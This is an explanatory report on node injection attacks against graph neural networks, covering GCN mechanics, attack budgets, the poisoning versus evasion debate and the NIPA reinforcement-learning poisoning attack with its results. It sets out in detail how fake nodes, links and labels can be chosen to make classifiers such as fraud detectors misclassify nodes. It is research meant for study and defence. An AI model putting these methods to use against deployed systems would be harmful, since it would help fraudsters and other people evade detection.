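# Node injection attacks on graph neural networks: poisoning, evasion and the cost of retraining defences

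## What does an injected node do to a graph neural network?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for graphs, which are sets of items (nodes) and the links between them. It classifies a node using the node's own features and those of the nodes linked to it. A node injection attack, which some papers call a graph injection attack, exploits this dependence on neighbours. The attacker adds new nodes and chooses their links and features, but leaves every existing node and link unchanged. If the attack works, the model misclassifies existing nodes.

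*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (Dai, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) lists uses of node classification that include detecting fraud in transaction networks, predicting user attributes on social media and predicting protein function. In fraud detection, a fraudster has a reason to want the model to give a wrong answer.

### Node classification and the GCN layer

Most of the research uses citation graphs such as Cora, in which 2,708 nodes represent papers and 5,429 links represent citations. Each paper belongs to one of seven classes and has 1,433 features that record the words in it. The model is given the class labels of a few papers and predicts the rest. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, gave their model 20 labelled papers per class, about 5% of Cora.

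Two matrices hold such a graph. The adjacency matrix $A$ has one row and one column per node, with a 1 wherever two nodes share a link. The feature matrix $X$ has one row of features per node. The model that Kipf and Welling built on them, the graph convolutional network (GCN), became the standard GNN. Each of its layers computes

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\,\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right), \qquad H^{(0)} = X.$$

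Here $\tilde A = A + I$ is the adjacency matrix with an extra link from every node to itself, so that a node keeps some of its own features. $\tilde D$ is the diagonal matrix of degrees (numbers of links), counting that self-link. $W^{(l)}$ holds the weights that training adjusts, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero. For a single node $v$ with neighbours $N(v)$, the same rule reads

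$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{u \in N(v)\cup\{v\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_u \tilde d_v}}\; h_u^{(l)}\, W^{(l)}\Big).$$

So the node takes a weighted sum over itself and its neighbours, and a neighbour with many links counts for less. Some other GNNs take a plain mean, which weights every neighbour of $v$ equally. One layer mixes in the direct neighbours, and a second brings in the neighbours' neighbours. According to *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani, 2026), two layers remain the most common choice because deeper GCNs tend to blur the differences between nodes. After the last layer, a softmax function turns each node's scores into class probabilities.

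Using the links between nodes improves classification. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) compares a two-layer GCN with an ordinary two-layer network that ignores links. The GCN classified 80% of nodes correctly, compared with 56% for the ordinary network.

### The graph after injection

Suppose the attacker adds $N_I$ nodes to a graph of $N$. Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *TDGIA*, an attack paper whose method comes later, write the result as two enlarged matrices:

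$$A' = \begin{bmatrix} A & V_I \\ V_I^{T} & A_I \end{bmatrix}, \qquad X' = \begin{bmatrix} X \\ X_I \end{bmatrix}.$$

The enlarged adjacency and feature matrices contain the original $A$ and $X$ unchanged. The attacker sets $V_I$, the links between old and new nodes; $A_I$, the links among the new nodes; and $X_I$, the new nodes' features. The size of a GCN's weight matrices depends on the number of features, not the number of nodes, so a trained GCN can process the larger graph without modification. The attacker can therefore inject nodes after training (evasion) as well as before it (poisoning).

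Injecting one neighbour for a target node $v$ adds a term to the sum and raises $\tilde d_v$, which shrinks the weights of all the existing terms. The weight of the target's own features falls from 1/2 to 1/3 if it already had one neighbour, but only from 1/21 to 1/22 if it already had twenty. Linking the injected node to more targets weakens its influence on each. With 100 links instead of one, its $\tilde d_u$ is 101 instead of 2, and its weight in each target's sum is about a seventh as large.

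With no limit on any of this the problem would be trivial, so every study sets a budget. Zou and colleagues state the attacker's task as

$$\min_{G'} \left|\{\, i \in T : M(G')_i = y_i \,\}\right| \quad \text{subject to} \quad N_I \le b, \;\; \deg(u) \le d \text{ for each injected } u, \;\; \|X_I\| \le \Delta_F.$$

The attacker tries to make the model $M$ classify as few of the target nodes $T$ correctly as possible, where $y_i$ is the true class of node $i$. The attacker can add at most $b$ nodes, each with at most $d$ links and features within a set range. Features are limited because a defender could easily filter out nodes with abnormal values. On ogbn-arxiv, a citation graph of 169,343 papers, Zou and colleagues allowed 500 new nodes, 100 links per node and feature values between −1 and 1, while genuine values run from −1.39 to 1.64.

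Other papers set different limits on the attacker. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (Lan and Yuan, 2026) compares attacks with one injected node and one link per target, and caps the number of active features rather than their size. *Cluster Attack* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2021) gives each target a single new link and forbids links among the fake nodes, because connected fake nodes are easier to detect.

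All these numbers are stand-ins for a change that nobody would notice, which is harder to define. For images, researchers can bound the distance between the original and the altered picture. Sun, Dou and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data* that "imperceptible" has no such ready definition on a graph. The results also depend a good deal on the budget chosen. *PEANUT* (2026), which presents another injection attack, reports that the damage grew with the budget in most cases. A misclassification rate (the share of targeted nodes that the model gets wrong after the attack) is therefore hard to interpret without the budget.

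### Why add nodes instead of changing them?

The early attacks on GNNs were graph modification attacks, which change links or features already in the graph. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) objects that a real adversary may not be able to change arbitrary links.

In a citation graph, changing the reference list of a published paper is hard. Publishing a fake paper is comparatively easy, as Zou and colleagues observe, and its author decides what it cites. Kipf and Welling treat citations as undirected links, so in a graph built that way, a fake paper becomes a neighbour of any genuine paper it cites. The fake paper's features then enter the genuine paper's sum, even though the genuine paper never cited the fake one.

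Node injection is harder in social networks than in citation networks. *Node Injection Attacks on Graphs via Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses Facebook as its example. To alter links between genuine members, an attacker would have to break into their accounts or the database, or persuade the members to make the changes. Creating fake profiles is easier, but the attacker still has to persuade real members to link to them. A budget that only counts links treats a citation and an accepted friend request as equally hard to get.

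According to Lan and Yuan, node injection is feasible where adversaries can create new entities but cannot modify historical records. Many open platforms meet this condition, but a graph whose owner vets every new node does not.

### What the attacker wants and knows

In this report, a targeted attack aims to make the model misclassify chosen nodes, such as a particular user, while an untargeted attack aims to lower accuracy across the graph. Some papers use the terms for whether the attacker wants a specific wrong class. Lan and Yuan, for example, aim at a single node but call their attack untargeted because any wrong class will do.

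An injected node also affects the target's neighbours through the second layer, so an attacker must take extra care to change one node's prediction without disturbing others. Wang and colleagues' attack objective penalises changes to the predicted labels of nodes near the targets.

With white-box access, the attacker knows the target model's design and parameters. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, call this a strong and often unrealistic assumption. With black-box access, the attacker can see neither. What the attacker does have varies from paper to paper:

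- Zou and colleagues grant the whole original graph and the labels of the training nodes. Ngo and colleagues would file that under "grey-box" and keep "black-box" for an attacker who has no labels either.
- Wang and colleagues, like Lan and Yuan, allow a limited number of queries, each of which returns the model's predicted scores.
- *PEANUT* relies on embeddings, the vectors that represent individual nodes, which is a generous reading of the term.

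An attacker who has data but cannot see the model usually trains a surrogate GNN on the available graph. The attacker plans the injection with full access to the surrogate's parameters, then uses the same injected nodes on the real target. This works to the extent that the two models have similar boundaries between classes. Lan and Yuan cite mismatched boundaries as a reason to query the target directly instead.

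### Why nodes with few links flip first

In a hypothetical example, each node carries one number. The model averages a node's number with those of its neighbours, and the sign of the average gives the class. The budget limits injected values to between −1 and 1.

A target with value 1 has two neighbours, with values 1 and 0.5. The three values sum to 2.5 and average about 0.83, so the class is positive. Two injected neighbours of value −1 lower the sum to 0.5, which is still positive, and a third lowers it to −0.5, which flips the class. If the target instead has 20 neighbours of value 1, the sum is 21. The attacker then needs 22 injected neighbours, because 21 only produce a tie at zero.

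The denominator of the average doesn't affect its sign, so the attacker only has to outweigh the sum $S$ over the target and its genuine neighbours. This takes more than $S/c$ injected nodes, where $c$ is the largest magnitude that the feature budget allows. Halving the range to ±0.5 raises the number of nodes needed for the two targets from 3 and 22 to 6 and 43. A limit on features therefore has a similar effect to a limit on nodes.

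GCN weights change the number of injections needed to flip each target. Suppose each genuine neighbour has nine links in all, while each injected node links only to the target. The genuine neighbours then weigh less than the injected nodes, and the two targets flip after 2 and 10 injections. Low-degree nodes are still the easier targets under either rule, as long as the genuine neighbours mostly agree with the target. A node with many neighbours that are already split between classes could be easy to flip too.

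In experiments, too, nodes with fewer links were generally misclassified more often. Ngo and colleagues measured misclassification by degree on Cora, averaging over four undefended GNNs and three strong attacks. The rate was 88% for nodes with one link, 61% for five links, 31% for ten and 6% for fourteen. The decline was uneven, with a rate of 47% and a very wide spread at twelve links. These attacks modify links instead of adding nodes, so the figures apply to injection only by analogy.

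*Mitigating the Structural Bias in Graph Adversarial Defenses* (2025) also shows that low-degree nodes make up most of Cora and of Citeseer, another common citation graph, and that GNNs classify them less accurately even without an attack. Ngo and colleagues select only targets that the model classified correctly beforehand, which keeps these existing errors out of their comparison by degree.

A high-degree node's predicted class is hard to change, but changes to its features spread to many other nodes. Mafi and colleagues studied an attacker who alters the features of existing nodes to shift a GCN's outputs as far as possible overall. In their simplified linear version of the model, the best attack makes its largest changes at high-degree nodes, in proportion to the square root of the degree.

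### Can injection change any GNN?

Zou and colleagues prove that any permutation-invariant model that depends on structure is vulnerable to injection, meaning that for some graph, adding nodes changes the prediction for a node that was already there. A model is permutation-invariant if the order in which the nodes are listed does not affect its predictions. It depends on structure if it gives some node different predictions in two graphs with the same node features but different links. The result does not apply to a classifier that ignores links. Such a classifier's predictions are fixed, so injection cannot change them, but it loses the accuracy that links provide.

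The proof is by contradiction. Take two graphs $G_1$ and $G_2$ with the same $N$ nodes and features but different links, and a node $v$ that the model classifies differently in each. Then:

1. Start from $G_1$ and inject copies of the other $N-1$ nodes, linked to $v$ and to each other exactly as in $G_2$.
2. Start from $G_2$ and inject copies of the other $N-1$ nodes, linked as in $G_1$.
3. Both results are the same graph. In each, $v$ has both neighbourhoods attached, and only the order of listing differs. A permutation-invariant model must therefore give $v$ the same prediction in both.
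4. If injection could never change a prediction, $v$ would keep its $G_1$ class in one and its $G_2$ class in the other. Those classes differ, so at least one of the two injections changed the prediction.

The argument does not establish which of the two graphs is vulnerable, or that the new prediction is wrong, since the injection could instead correct a mistake. The injected features are ordinary because they are copied from features already in the graph. The main limitation is the number of injected nodes, because the lemma proves only that some injection works, not that a small one does. The construction nearly doubles the graph, so on ogbn-arxiv it would add 169,342 nodes, whereas Zou and colleagues allowed 500 in their experiments.

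## How do poisoning and evasion differ, and which is more realistic?

In an evasion attack, the owner trains the model on a clean graph, and the injected nodes appear only in the graph used for predictions. In a poisoning attack, the owner trains or retrains the model on a graph that already contains the injected nodes. The same nodes can succeed in one setting and fail in the other, and researchers disagree about which setting is more realistic.

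### The two problems as formulas

Write $M_\theta$ for a GNN with parameters $\theta$, the numbers in its weight matrices. Training on a graph $H$ means choosing the parameters with the lowest total loss on the labelled nodes $L$:

$$\theta(H) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{j \in L} \ell\big(M_\theta(H)_j,\, y_j\big).$$

The loss $\ell$ is large when the model gives node $j$'s true class a low probability. Let $\Phi(G)$ be the set of graphs that the attacker can build from the clean graph $G$ within the budget. As before, $T$ is the set of target nodes. An evasion attacker solves

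$$\min_{G' \in \Phi(G)} \left|\{\, i \in T : M_{\theta(G)}(G')_i = y_i \,\}\right|,$$

while a poisoning attacker solves

$$\min_{G' \in \Phi(G)} \left|\{\, i \in T : M_{\theta(G')}(G')_i = y_i \,\}\right|.$$

The formulas for poisoning and evasion differ only in the graph inside $\theta(\cdot)$, which is the graph used to train the model. The survey by Sun and colleagues also covers both settings with a single formula, leaving the training graph unspecified.

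In the evasion problem, the trained parameters $\theta(G)$ stay fixed whatever the attacker injects. Poisoning is a bilevel problem because each candidate graph has its own trained model, so the attacker's minimisation contains the minimisation that trains the model.

Poisoning takes much more computation than evasion, even for a tiny attack. Suppose an attacker adds one node with fixed features and one link to Cora, where it has 2,708 possible neighbours. An evasion attacker with a surrogate model can test each neighbour by running the surrogate once. To find the exact answer, a poisoning attacker would have to train 2,708 models. With two links, the number of models rises to 3,665,278.

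Attackers therefore look for shortcuts, usually through gradients, which estimate how a small change to the graph would change the attacker's loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}$. For poisoning, the gradient has two parts:

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}}{dG'} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}}{\partial G'} + \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}}{\partial \theta}\cdot\frac{d\theta(G')}{dG'}.$$

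The first part is the change's direct effect on the predictions with the parameters fixed, which is all an evasion attacker needs. The second part is its effect through training, where the change shifts the learned parameters, which in turn shift the predictions.

Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, compute both parts for an attack that changes existing links. If each training step has the form $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta_t, G')$, with step size $\alpha$, then

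$$\frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{dG'} = \frac{d\theta_t}{dG'} - \alpha\,\frac{d}{dG'}\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta_t, G'),$$

and they follow this chain back to the starting weights. A link either exists or doesn't, so they treat links as continuous only while computing the gradient. They then flip the single link with the best score and repeat. The full calculation takes a lot of time and memory. They also test a cheaper version that drops the second part, and with it any account of how training responds.

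Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) introduced the modification attack Nettack in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*. They state the two-level problem, but choose their changes against a surrogate model with fixed parameters, and only then retrain a model on the changed graph to measure the damage. So "poisoning attack" can mean an attack that anticipates retraining, or one planned like an evasion attack and scored after retraining.

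Injection attacks also differ in whether the fake nodes carry labels. In NIPA, the attack by Sun and colleagues, the fake nodes join the labelled set $L$, and the attacker chooses their labels as well as their links. *Scalable Attack on Graph Data by Injecting Vicious Nodes* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2020) presents another injection attack, AFGSM, in which $L$ contains only genuine nodes. Unlabelled fake nodes still affect training, because a GCN adds their features to the sums it computes for the labelled nodes they link to.

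### One target, three injections

A made-up example shows how poisoning and evasion differ. Suppose a GNN combines each node's features with those of its neighbours and reduces the result to one number. Training sets a threshold halfway between the mean values of the labelled nodes in two classes. The means are +1 and −1, so the threshold is 0. The target node belongs to the class with mean +1, has a value of 0.4 and is unlabelled during training.

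| What the injection does | Threshold after retraining | Fixed model (threshold 0) | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the target to −0.2 and the first class's mean to 0.2 | −0.4 | Wrong | Right |
| Leaves the target at 0.4 and moves the second class's mean to 0 | 0.5 | Right | Wrong |
| Moves the target to −0.2 and leaves both means alone | 0 | Wrong | Wrong |

In the top row, the fake nodes lower the target's own class along with the target. Retraining moves the threshold from 0 to (0.2 − 1)/2 = −0.4, which puts the target back on the correct side. In the middle row, the fake nodes link to labelled members of the other class and not to the target. Retraining moves the threshold past the target, to (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. An attacker who looked only at the first part of the gradient would have no reason to make this injection. The bottom row shows what might happen if the fake nodes link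 only to the target, far from any labelled node.

Published claims conflict about which setting does more harm. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Adversarial Learning on Graph*, remark that poisoning mostly works badly because retraining softens the attack, as in the top row. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) cites earlier work for the claim that poisoning is more damaging, and gives this as its reason for studying poisoning. Both patterns are possible, and only measurements can show how common each is. For attacks that change links, Ngo and colleagues often find more errors after retraining.

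### Why poisoning became the early default

Standard node classification is transductive, meaning that the training graph includes the nodes to be classified, without their labels. In Cora, the model trains on the labelled papers while the unlabelled ones are present with their links and features. A labelled paper's loss depends on its neighbours, many of which have no label, so altering the unlabelled part of the graph also alters training. In image classification, by contrast, tampering with a test picture does not affect training, because the model learns from other pictures.

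Zügner and colleagues concluded from this that attacks on a fixed model are "not realistic" in a transductive setting. The model's owner uses training and test data together to learn a new model before each set of predictions, and so will train on the manipulated data. They added that the usual division into poisoning and evasion suits graphs poorly, since an attack on test nodes is also an attack on training.

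Wang and colleagues applied the same argument to node injection when they designed AFGSM, reasoning that an attack has to keep working after the owner retrains on the graph containing the fake nodes. In their survey, Chen and colleagues likewise attribute the popularity of poisoning attacks to the spread of transductive learning.

This reasoning has a gap, because "transductive" means only that the targets were present during training, not that the owner retrains after the attacker arrives. The owner could train a model on all of Cora on Monday and still be using it on Tuesday, when the fake papers appear. Zügner and colleagues list this fixed-model attack as a simpler variant of their problem. Their conclusion holds when the owner retrains before every set of predictions.

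### Two separate distinctions

Poisoning and evasion differ in whether the attack comes before or after training. Transductive and inductive settings differ in whether the targets are there during training. The two choices are independent, which gives four combinations:

| | Targets present during training (transductive) | Targets absent during training (inductive) |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack before training (poisoning)** | Fake papers enter a citation graph, and the owner then trains on the whole graph to classify its unlabelled papers | Fake accounts join a social network before training, and the model later misclassifies genuine users who sign up afterwards |
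| **Attack after training (evasion)** | The owner trains on the clean graph, targets included, and fake nodes appear later | The owner trains on the clean graph, and the targets and the fake nodes both appear later |

Ngo and colleagues test both evasion and poisoning in the transductive setting with one procedure. They train a model on the clean graph, attack a target and record the fixed model's prediction to test evasion. Then they train again on the attacked graph, with the same settings, and record the new prediction to test poisoning. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022) study evasion in the inductive setting in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, and list "evasion" and "inductive" as separate assumptions.

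The bottom left cell, transductive evasion, has a serious flaw as a test of defences. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (Gosch, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) points out that the defender has already seen the clean graph with every target in it. The defender can store that graph and, at prediction time, use it in place of whatever graph arrives. The predictions then never change, so the model is perfectly robust and loses no accuracy. This is especially easy against injection, because the defender only has to delete every node that was absent during training.

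Such a defence would be impractical on a growing graph, because it would also delete every genuine new node. But Gosch and colleagues found that published defences benefit from a milder form of the same trick. They re-examined adversarial training, in which the defender attacks the model during training so that it learns to resist attacks. Earlier work had combined this with self-training, where a first model guesses labels for the unlabelled nodes and the final model learns from those guesses. The first model makes its guesses using the clean graph, so they leak information about that graph to the final model.

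For a GCN on Cora, most of the gain in robustness came from self-training, and adversarial training alone could even make the model less robust. A more flexible GNN kept almost constant accuracy under severe attack by memorising which features went with which guessed label and largely ignoring the links. These experiments changed links and injected no nodes, but the leak would be the same under node injection.

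Memorising doesn't work in the inductive setting, where the model has to classify nodes it has never seen. *EvA* (2025), which presents an attack based on evolutionary search, argues that transductive tests give a false sense of robustness and includes them only for completeness. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) accepts this criticism but still follows earlier work in using transductive evasion, and leaves the realistic version to later research. The survey by Sun and colleagues calls inductive learning the most realistic setting but found few studies of node-level tasks that used it.

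### The dispute over realism

Fang, Wen and colleagues (2022) call poisoning more realistic than evasion, and more difficult because the owner retrains the model. Their paper presents *GANI*, an injection attack that also trains only on genuine labels. Tao, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks*, consider evasion more realistic. They object that poisoning, unlike evasion, requires the fake nodes to be in the training set and makes the model train on labels that nobody knows. An attacker may not know what standard the owner uses to label nodes.

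Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2021) also favour evasion in *Graph Robustness Benchmark*, which sets common rules for testing attacks and defences. They write that the most common real case is a model that its owner has already trained and deployed in secret, but they give no data on deployed systems. Newer attack papers also choose evasion, with *PEANUT* describing it as the real-world setting and *JANUS* (2025) picking black-box evasion as one of the most challenging scenarios. Fang and colleagues say much the same about the difficulty of poisoning, so difficulty is a poor guide to which attack is more realistic.

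Zheng and colleagues have a more specific complaint about poisoning attacks that claim to be unnoticeable. Such attacks keep the altered graph close to the original by some measure. Nettack, for example, uses a statistical test to check that the numbers of links per node still follow a similar distribution. But a defender can only run that comparison with the original graph in hand:

- A defender who has the original can simply train on it, and the poisoning achieves nothing.
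- A defender who lacks the original has nothing to compare the altered graph with, so its closeness to the original protects the attacker from no one.

Unlike with a graph, a person can see that an image looks normal without having the original. Zheng and colleagues add that even a defender who noticed an odd distribution of links could hardly work out which nodes were responsible. They recommend judging unnoticeability by what a defender could detect. Some defences work without the original graph by giving less weight to links between nodes with dissimilar features.

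This is a good argument against one way of setting budgets, but it doesn't show that poisoning is rare. Zheng and colleagues say that defenders in data poisoning generally don't have the original graph, and those are the defenders poisoning can hurt.

### If the owner retrains on a schedule

Much of the disagreement over which attack is more realistic comes from treating the model as either fixed forever or retrained immediately. Suppose a social network retrains its GNN every Sunday on the whole current graph, and an attacker creates fake accounts on Tuesday. Until Sunday, the accounts are an evasion attack because the model is fixed. On Sunday they become training data, and the attack becomes poisoning.

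The three injections from the threshold example differ in when they cause errors. The first causes an error on Tuesday that disappears on Sunday. The second causes one only from Sunday on. The third causes one throughout, at least while the rest of the graph stays the same.

So whether Fang and colleagues are right depends on when the attacker benefits. A fraudster who needs one payment approved on Wednesday has no reason to care whether the attack still works on Sunday. Someone running a spam account for months needs an attack that survives many rounds of retraining.

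Tao and colleagues object that a poisoning attacker must get fake nodes into the training graph and doesn't know what labels they will have. The first requirement takes no extra effort here, because scheduled retraining includes the fake nodes unless the owner filters out new accounts. The label problem is more serious, but it applies only to attacks that depend on labelled fakes, such as NIPA. It doesn't affect AFGSM or GANI, whose training loss covers only genuine nodes. Even for NIPA, the problem depends on the site, since the attacker can choose the fakes' labels if members select their own category, but not if staff assign them.

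The dilemma posed by Zheng and colleagues is also weaker here. The owner has an older graph, from last Sunday, but training on that alone would exclude the week's genuine newcomers along with the fakes. The owner can still compare this week's new accounts with those of earlier weeks, so an attacker gains something by making fake accounts look typical. This check is easier than it would be for a modification attack, because only the new accounts are suspect, but it is less reliable if earlier fakes are already in the record. Even so, a defender could carry it out in practice, which is what Zheng and colleagues ask for.

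Their own evasion setting makes an assumption too, that the owner trains on trusted data. In the example, that assumption is safe for the first training run, but after that it holds only if somebody vets each week's accounts before Sunday.

Gosch and colleagues argue that robustness to evasion matters most where the data change naturally, because only then can an attacker hide malicious changes among legitimate ones. Owners of such graphs also have the most reason to retrain. An owner who retrains weekly needs to test both the fixed model, to measure the damage until the next retraining, and the retrained model, to measure the damage that remains afterwards.

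## How does NIPA poison a graph with reinforcement learning?

NIPA (node injection poisoning attack) builds a poisoned graph one link at a time. Sun, Wang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Node Injections* (2020), use reinforcement learning to choose the links. A program called an agent tries actions, receives rewards and gradually learns which actions earn more reward. Here an action adds a link to a fake node, and the reward depends on whether a GCN trained on the resulting graph makes more mistakes. The attack is untargeted. It searches for a good solution to the two-level poisoning problem by trial and error, so it doesn't need to compute a gradient through training.

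### One link at a time

The attacker starts by adding a fixed number of fake nodes, which have random class labels and no links. The agent then repeats this cycle until it has used up its budget of links:

1. It picks one of the fake nodes.
2. It picks a second node, genuine or fake, and links the two.
3. It picks a class label for the first node, which replaces that node's old label.
4. The attacker's own classifier, trained on the new graph, determines the reward.

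The agent chooses each action based on the state, which consists of the current poisoned graph and the fake nodes' current labels. NIPA encodes the graph by computing a vector for each node with a method called structure2vec and averaging these vectors. It encodes the labels with a small neural network.

Splitting each action into three choices greatly reduces the number of options the agent has to compare. Cora-ML, one of the graphs in the experiments, has 2,810 nodes and seven classes. Adding 10% more nodes as fakes means 281 fake nodes and 3,091 nodes in total. An agent that compared every combination of fake node, second node and label would face 281 × 3,091 × 7 options, or about 6.1 million, for every link. Choosing the three in sequence leaves 281 + 3,091 + 7 = 3,379 options.

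To make this saving, the agent chooses a fake node before it compares the possible partners, so it can miss a good pair if the fake node in that pair looks unpromising by itself.

### Three networks and a reward of plus or minus one

NIPA uses Q-learning, which estimates a value $Q$ for each action in each state. This is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and chooses well afterwards:

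$$Q^*(s_t, a_t) = r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s_{t+1}, a').$$

Here $s_t$ is the state, $a_t$ the action and $r_t$ the reward at step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, which Sun and colleagues set to 0.9, makes later rewards count for less. Three separate neural networks estimate the values of the three choices:

- $Q^{(1)}$ scores each fake node, given the state.
- $Q^{(2)}$ scores each possible partner, given the state and the chosen fake node.
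- $Q^{(3)}$ scores each label, given the state and the chosen fake node. The partner is not among its inputs.

The agent usually takes the option with the highest score, but sometimes picks at random so that it keeps exploring. It stores its past steps and trains the networks on random samples of them.

To compute the reward, the attacker trains a surrogate model on the current graph $G'_t$, fake labels included, and measures the share of nodes $A_t$ that it gets wrong. The reward is

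$$r_t = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } A_{t+1} > A_t \\ -1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Sun and colleagues chose this reward over the error rate itself because adding one link barely changes the error rate, which made learning unstable. Giving a reward at every step also helps because the sequences of actions are long.

But this rewards the agent for the number of links that add errors, rather than for the number of errors they add. Ignoring the discount, ten links that each cause one more error earn +10. One link that causes thirty errors, followed by nine that change nothing, earns 1 − 9 = −8, although it leaves three times as many nodes misclassified. The discount also makes the agent favour early rewards. A reward 50 links ahead counts for only about 0.5% of an immediate one, while a full attack on Cora-ML can take about 1,600 links.

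The 2019 version of Sun and colleagues' paper calculates $A_t$ from the nodes in a validation set, whereas the published version uses those in the training set. A classifier can fit the labels of its training nodes and still do badly elsewhere, so errors on those nodes could be a poor guide to errors on the unlabelled ones.

### The experiment

Sun and colleagues tested NIPA on Citeseer (2,110 nodes after they dropped the disconnected parts), Cora-ML and PubMed (19,717 nodes). They used 10% of the nodes for training and 10% for validation, and measured accuracy on the other 80%. They added fake nodes equal to 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of the graph, with a budget of as many links per fake node, on average, as genuine nodes have. After each attack they trained a two-layer GCN on the poisoned graph. They averaged the results over five random splits.

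The comparison includes random injection, which places links at random, and a variant of NIPA that chooses links as usual but leaves the fake nodes with random labels. The table gives the GCN's accuracy in per cent.

| | Citeseer | Cora-ML | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clean graph** | 77.3 | 85.4 | 85.6 |
| **1% fake nodes:** random injection | 75.8 | 84.0 | 84.9 |
| NIPA with random labels | 71.9 | 80.4 | 84.1 |
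| NIPA | 70.1 | 79.0 | 82.4 |
| **10% fake nodes:** random injection | 71.5 | 75.6 | 77.0 |
| NIPA with random labels | 63.0 | 72.1 | 70.4 |
| NIPA | 62.0 | 69.8 | 69.0 |

NIPA did the most damage on every graph and at every budget. Its advantage is clearest with few fake nodes. At a 1% budget on Cora-ML, it lowered the GCN's accuracy by 6.4 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for random injection. At 10%, the losses were 15.6 and 9.7 points, so random injection did more than 60% as much damage as NIPA.

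Sun and colleagues also compared NIPA with an adapted version of a gradient-based attack that normally changes existing links. The adapted attack performed poorly. At a 10% injection rate on Cora-ML, it left the GCN with 76.2% accuracy, slightly higher than random injection did.

NIPA did more damage when each fake node had more links, and when Sun and colleagues randomly deleted some of the graph's genuine links before the attack. Both results fit the earlier finding that nodes with few links are easier to flip.

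### How much do the labels matter?

Choosing labels well added little. NIPA beat its random-label variant on all three graphs at all four budgets, by between 0.7 and 2.3 points. Each gap is smaller than the standard deviation of the variant's results over the five splits, though the consistent direction suggests the effect is real.

This comparison isolates the effect of label choice. It does not show how much damage comes from the fake nodes having labels at all, because they have labels in every attack in the table, including random injection. On Cora-ML, the genuine training set has 281 nodes, so adding 281 fake nodes means the attacker supplies half the labels the GCN learns from. Even at a 1% injection rate, the attacker supplies 28 of the 309 labels.

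A later experiment gives some idea of how attacks perform without this advantage. Fang and colleagues attacked the same Cora-ML graph, with the same proportions of training, validation and test nodes, but calculated the training loss only on genuine nodes. They also kept the fake nodes' features similar to those of genuine nodes. With 5% fake nodes, their attack, GANI, reduced a GCN's accuracy from 85.4% to 80.8%. Five other attacks that they adapted to this setting left it between 84.2% and 85.3%.

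In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, random injection at 5% reduced the GCN's accuracy to 82.0%, and NIPA reduced it to 74.6%. So random links under NIPA's rules did more harm than five purpose-built attacks did under stricter rules. The studies differ in other ways, including the number of links per fake node, but the rules probably account for a good part of NIPA's success.

An attacker has this advantage only where the site doesn't assign the labels. Sun and colleagues give the example of a financial platform that predicts each user's risk, but such a platform would presumably assign the labels itself.

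### Noise for features

NIPA gives each fake node the average feature vector of the genuine nodes, plus random noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one for every feature. It does not optimise these features. Sun and colleagues describe them as similar to the genuine features.

Fang and colleagues disagree, because real feature vectors are extremely sparse and the noise may be much larger than the average. In Citeseer, for example, each paper has 3,703 features, which are either 0 or 1 and mostly 0. Their averages are close to zero, so the added noise makes nearly half of a fake node's values negative. Genuine values are never negative, so a defender could find every fake node by looking for negative numbers. The fake vectors are also far too long. A genuine paper with 36 active features has a vector of length 6, while the noise alone typically has a length of about 61.

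Unless the model rescales its inputs, vectors this large would also have a large effect on the sums that a GCN computes for neighbouring nodes. That may be another reason random injection did so much damage.

Ju, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Black-box Node Injection Attack for Graph Neural Networks*, adapted NIPA to evasion and tested it with better features, injecting up to three nodes per target. On Cora, one NIPA node per target reduced accuracy from 81.5% to 80.9%, barely better than random injection, which reduced it to 81.1%. When they replaced NIPA's noise with features learned by their own attack, accuracy fell to 77.4%. With three nodes per target, the same replacement lowered it from 77.8% to 71.4%.

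These figures are little evidence of how well NIPA works as a poisoning attack. A fixed model never learns from the fake nodes' labels, so NIPA's choice of labels, one of the three choices it makes, had no effect. The figures do suggest that NIPA's links could do much more harm if the fake nodes had better features.

Independent tests of the original attack are hard to find. Fang et al. and Chen et al. both left NIPA out of their comparisons, citing the lack of code from its authors. Chen et al. add that adapting it to their evasion setting would have meant redesigning the agent's decision process.

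Sun and colleagues also chose an easy victim, attacking only an undefended GCN. The attacker's surrogate was a GCN too, so the attack never had to transfer to a different kind of model. Zou and colleagues similarly criticise earlier attacks in general for being tested only against weak models.

### Does the poisoned graph look normal?

Sun and colleagues report that the poisoned graphs stay statistically similar to the clean ones. They compared the graphs on five measures, including how unevenly links are spread over the nodes (the Gini coefficient), the average distance between nodes, and the number of triangles (three nodes that all link to each other).

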